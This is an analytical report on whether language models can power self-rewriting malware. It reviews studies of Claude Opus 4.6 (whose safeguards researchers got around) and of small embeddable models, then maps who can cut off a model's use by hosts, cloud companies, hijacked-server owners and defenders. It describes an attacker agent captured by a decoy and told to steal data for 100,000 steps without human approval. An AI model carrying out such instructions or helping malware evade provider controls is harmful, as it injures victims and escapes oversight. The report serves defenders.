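Rewriting helps malware only if it changes something a scanner looks for. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues measured this in May 2026 in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, using Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model whose safeguards they had to get around. The model wrote 200 versions of a program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. Automated tests checked the code and returned any errors to the model, so nobody had to repair it by hand.

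For 100 versions, the researchers told the model only what the code should do. For the other 100, they also supplied a record of earlier versions and asked for something different. They then measured the distance between versions as the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one into that of another, on a scale where 0 means identical. Asking for variety raised the average distance only from 0.38 to 0.43 for the encryption code, which already varied a lot, but from 0.085 to 0.38 for the code that joins the program's parts together.

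With discounts for repeated prompt text, each working version cost $0.41 without the request for variety and $0.73 with it. The versions still had a lot in common. For two of the program's four parts, a single text pattern matched all 100 versions in either group, and no part needed more than three patterns. Someone who recovered one copy could probably write a rule to detect the rest.

This result may not apply to programs with a different structure, and the researchers did not test commercial antivirus products or detection of running programs. It is still relevant to self-rewriting malware, because each new version has to keep whatever it needs to request the next one.

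The experiment shows what a strong hosted model can do, but not whether a program needs one. Hortea and colleagues also gave the file-finding task to seven small open models and concluded that frontier models remained essential. The best of the seven, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, produced working code in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%. But the study did not test any models between that one and Claude Opus 4.6, a range that includes Codestral and gpt-oss-20b.

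### Models small enough to embed

The same four researchers tested the seven small models more thoroughly in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, October 2026). They asked whether malware could carry its own model and so work without an internet connection. The models had between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers had them write code that lists a computer's files and code for a backdoor, each in Python and in Lua, a less common programming language.

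Models under 300 million parameters never succeeded when given a plain request. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a working file lister in Python in 18% of attempts, and had a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. For the backdoor, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts was 5% in Python and zero in Lua.

When the researchers broke the task into detailed steps and added worked examples, the largest model's chance of at least one success in five attempts rose to between 99% and 100% on both tasks in both languages. However, the researchers had by then worked out how the program should operate, so the model mainly had to translate their steps into code. A malware author who can write such instructions can probably write the code too. The malware would also have to include the instructions, which would give scanners a fixed text to look for.

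Another result suggests that small models would struggle with self-rewriting. When the researchers restricted which programming libraries the code could use, the largest model's chance of success on the Python file lister fell from 72% to zero. A self-rewriting program must also restrict the model, because certain parts of the code have to keep working exactly as before. The study didn't test rewriting, so this is only an indication.

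Size is the other obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up about 3 GB, roughly 300 times the size of PromptLock's built-in script interpreter. Compression could shrink the model to perhaps a quarter of its size, but Hortea and colleagues did not test whether the compressed model would still write working code. They ran the models on a data-centre graphics card with 32 GB of memory, which few victims have, and judged them too demanding for widespread use in malware.

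| Model | Download | Hardware in the test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral, 22 billion parameters | 12 GB | One gaming graphics card | Rewriting malware, with human repairs | 73% of variants less detected; 20–86% of those worked |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 GB | Not reported separately | Writing ransomware scripts | Encryption ran in 80% of attempts, usually with errors |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | Two data-centre graphics cards | Writing ransomware scripts | Encryption ran correctly in 90% of attempts |
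| Claude Opus 4.6 | None (hosted) | None needed | Writing a data-stealing program | 200 working versions at $0.41–$0.73 each |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | About 3 GB | One data-centre graphics card | Writing one short component | 0–100% chance of success in five attempts, depending on task and instructions |

These success rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and definitions of success differ. Together, they suggest that rewriting a short script doesn't require a frontier model or a provider, but does require a model too large to hide easily on a victim's computer. The script's author would probably run the model on another machine.

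### Who can intervene

Using an open-weight model doesn't always put a program beyond anyone's control. That depends on whose machine runs the model.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off access | What the victim's defender can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosting company | The host | The host | A connection to a known AI service |
| The attacker's own server | The attacker | The cloud company, if the server is rented | A connection to an unfamiliar server |
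| A hijacked server | The server's owner, if it keeps logs | The owner or its cloud company | A connection to an unrelated organisation |
| The victim's computer | The defender, with access to the computer | The defender | A large model file and heavy computing, but no requests leaving |

Malware can use an open-weight model through a hosting company, as PROMPTSTEAL did through Hugging Face. The host can do almost everything that Google can do with Gemini, including running classifiers and revoking keys. The main difference is that several companies may offer the same model, so if one closes the attacker's account, the attacker can move to another and expect the same instruction to work. The company that made the model can't intervene, because it doesn't handle the requests.

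If an attacker runs the model on a rented server, the cloud company knows who is paying, how powerful the machine is and how much data it sends, but it normally can't tell from encrypted traffic that the machine is rewriting malware. Identity checks aimed at the training of advanced models wouldn't help either, since the attacker needs only one server. A server generating 1,000 tokens a second could give each of 1,800 infected computers a new 2,000-token version of the malware every hour.

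The server is also a weak point. Infected computers need its address, so an investigator who recovers one copy of the program can report the address to the cloud company. Shutting down the server then has much the same effect as revoking a shared key. If the attacker owns the hardware, police may have to find and seize it. In either case, the victim's defenders can block the address, but they may have trouble noticing the traffic, which stayed below 30 kilobytes a second in one of Raz and colleagues' tests.

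A company that runs a model library, such as Hugging Face, can see that somebody downloaded a model. If the model is popular, the download is almost no evidence of what the person intends to do with it. The company could remove the files, but that wouldn't affect copies people already have.

Many people run open models on their own servers and accidentally leave those servers exposed to the internet. Sysdig, a cloud security company, explains that Ollama, a popular program for running models, doesn't require a password by default. Someone who finds an exposed server can hijack it and use its models with no quota, bill or account in their name.

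In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack tool that depends on such servers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec had set up a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The attackers sent it their agent's full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. They told the model to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) also describes an agent intended to run a whole attack by itself.

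Symantec's decoy recorded what the attackers wanted but did not carry it out, so the case doesn't show how well the agent works. The published instructions also don't mention rewriting the agent's own code. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, but most came from people looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. Counting them all as AI-driven attacks would greatly exaggerate the threat.

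Other decoys have caught similar activity. Zenity Labs saw three operators use its exposed servers to power hacking tools between March and May 2026. Techzine reported 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems in December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that sold the stolen access. So criminals already sell access to hijacked models, although none of these reports describes a self-rewriting program using one.

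The owner of a hijacked server is in the best position to stop the misuse. They can require a password, and any logs they keep may contain the attacker's full instructions, as Symantec's did. But an owner who left the server open may not be checking logs. Some exposed systems are gateways to a company's paid account with a commercial provider. The provider still receives these requests and can run its classifiers on them, although the account belongs to the victim.

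Malware that brings its own model sends no requests for anyone else to inspect. The defender can search the victim's computer for the model file, unusual memory use and long periods of heavy processor activity. At an assumed ten tokens a second, writing a 2,000-token program would keep an ordinary computer busy for more than three minutes. Hortea and colleagues suggest also looking for repeated cycles in which a program generates code, runs it, fails and tries again.

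Developer tools can produce the same pattern, and lawful programs may increasingly include their own models. If the victim already has a model installed, the malware could use it, leaving no new model file to find. The defender could still check which program was using the model, much as network monitoring can show which program contacted a hosted one.

### The gap between open and closed models

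Closed models usually gain a new ability before open-weight ones do, so provider controls are worth having for the most dangerous abilities. If only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw, providers can give defenders access first, and software companies have some time to fix their products before an open-weight model catches up. The benefit is temporary for each ability, but it returns whenever a closed model gains a new one first.

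Rewriting a script is probably too easy for this to matter. PROMPTFLUX's author chose Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2024. An open model released more than a year later, gpt-oss-20b, reliably wrote simple scripts in Raz and colleagues' tests. If PROMPTFLUX needed a stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash, it could use an open one.

For this kind of malware, the gap between open and closed models matters less than the gap between models that need a server and those small enough to run unnoticed on a victim's computer. Benchmark comparisons of the best open models don't measure the second gap. If small models improve enough to rewrite code reliably, malware authors will no longer need a server that a cloud company can shut down, even if the best closed models stay just as far ahead.

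Hosted models are still more convenient for attackers. PROMPTFLUX needs only a short script and a key, whereas an attacker who runs their own model has to pay for a server or keep finding exposed ones. All six malware families in the earlier comparison called hosted models, though searches for embedded keys would miss programs that don't call them.

Provider controls can push some attackers towards running their own models. The provider can then no longer read their requests or link their accounts. But on a network where many programs contact Google every day, a program that contacts an unknown server is easier to notice and block than one that contacts Gemini.
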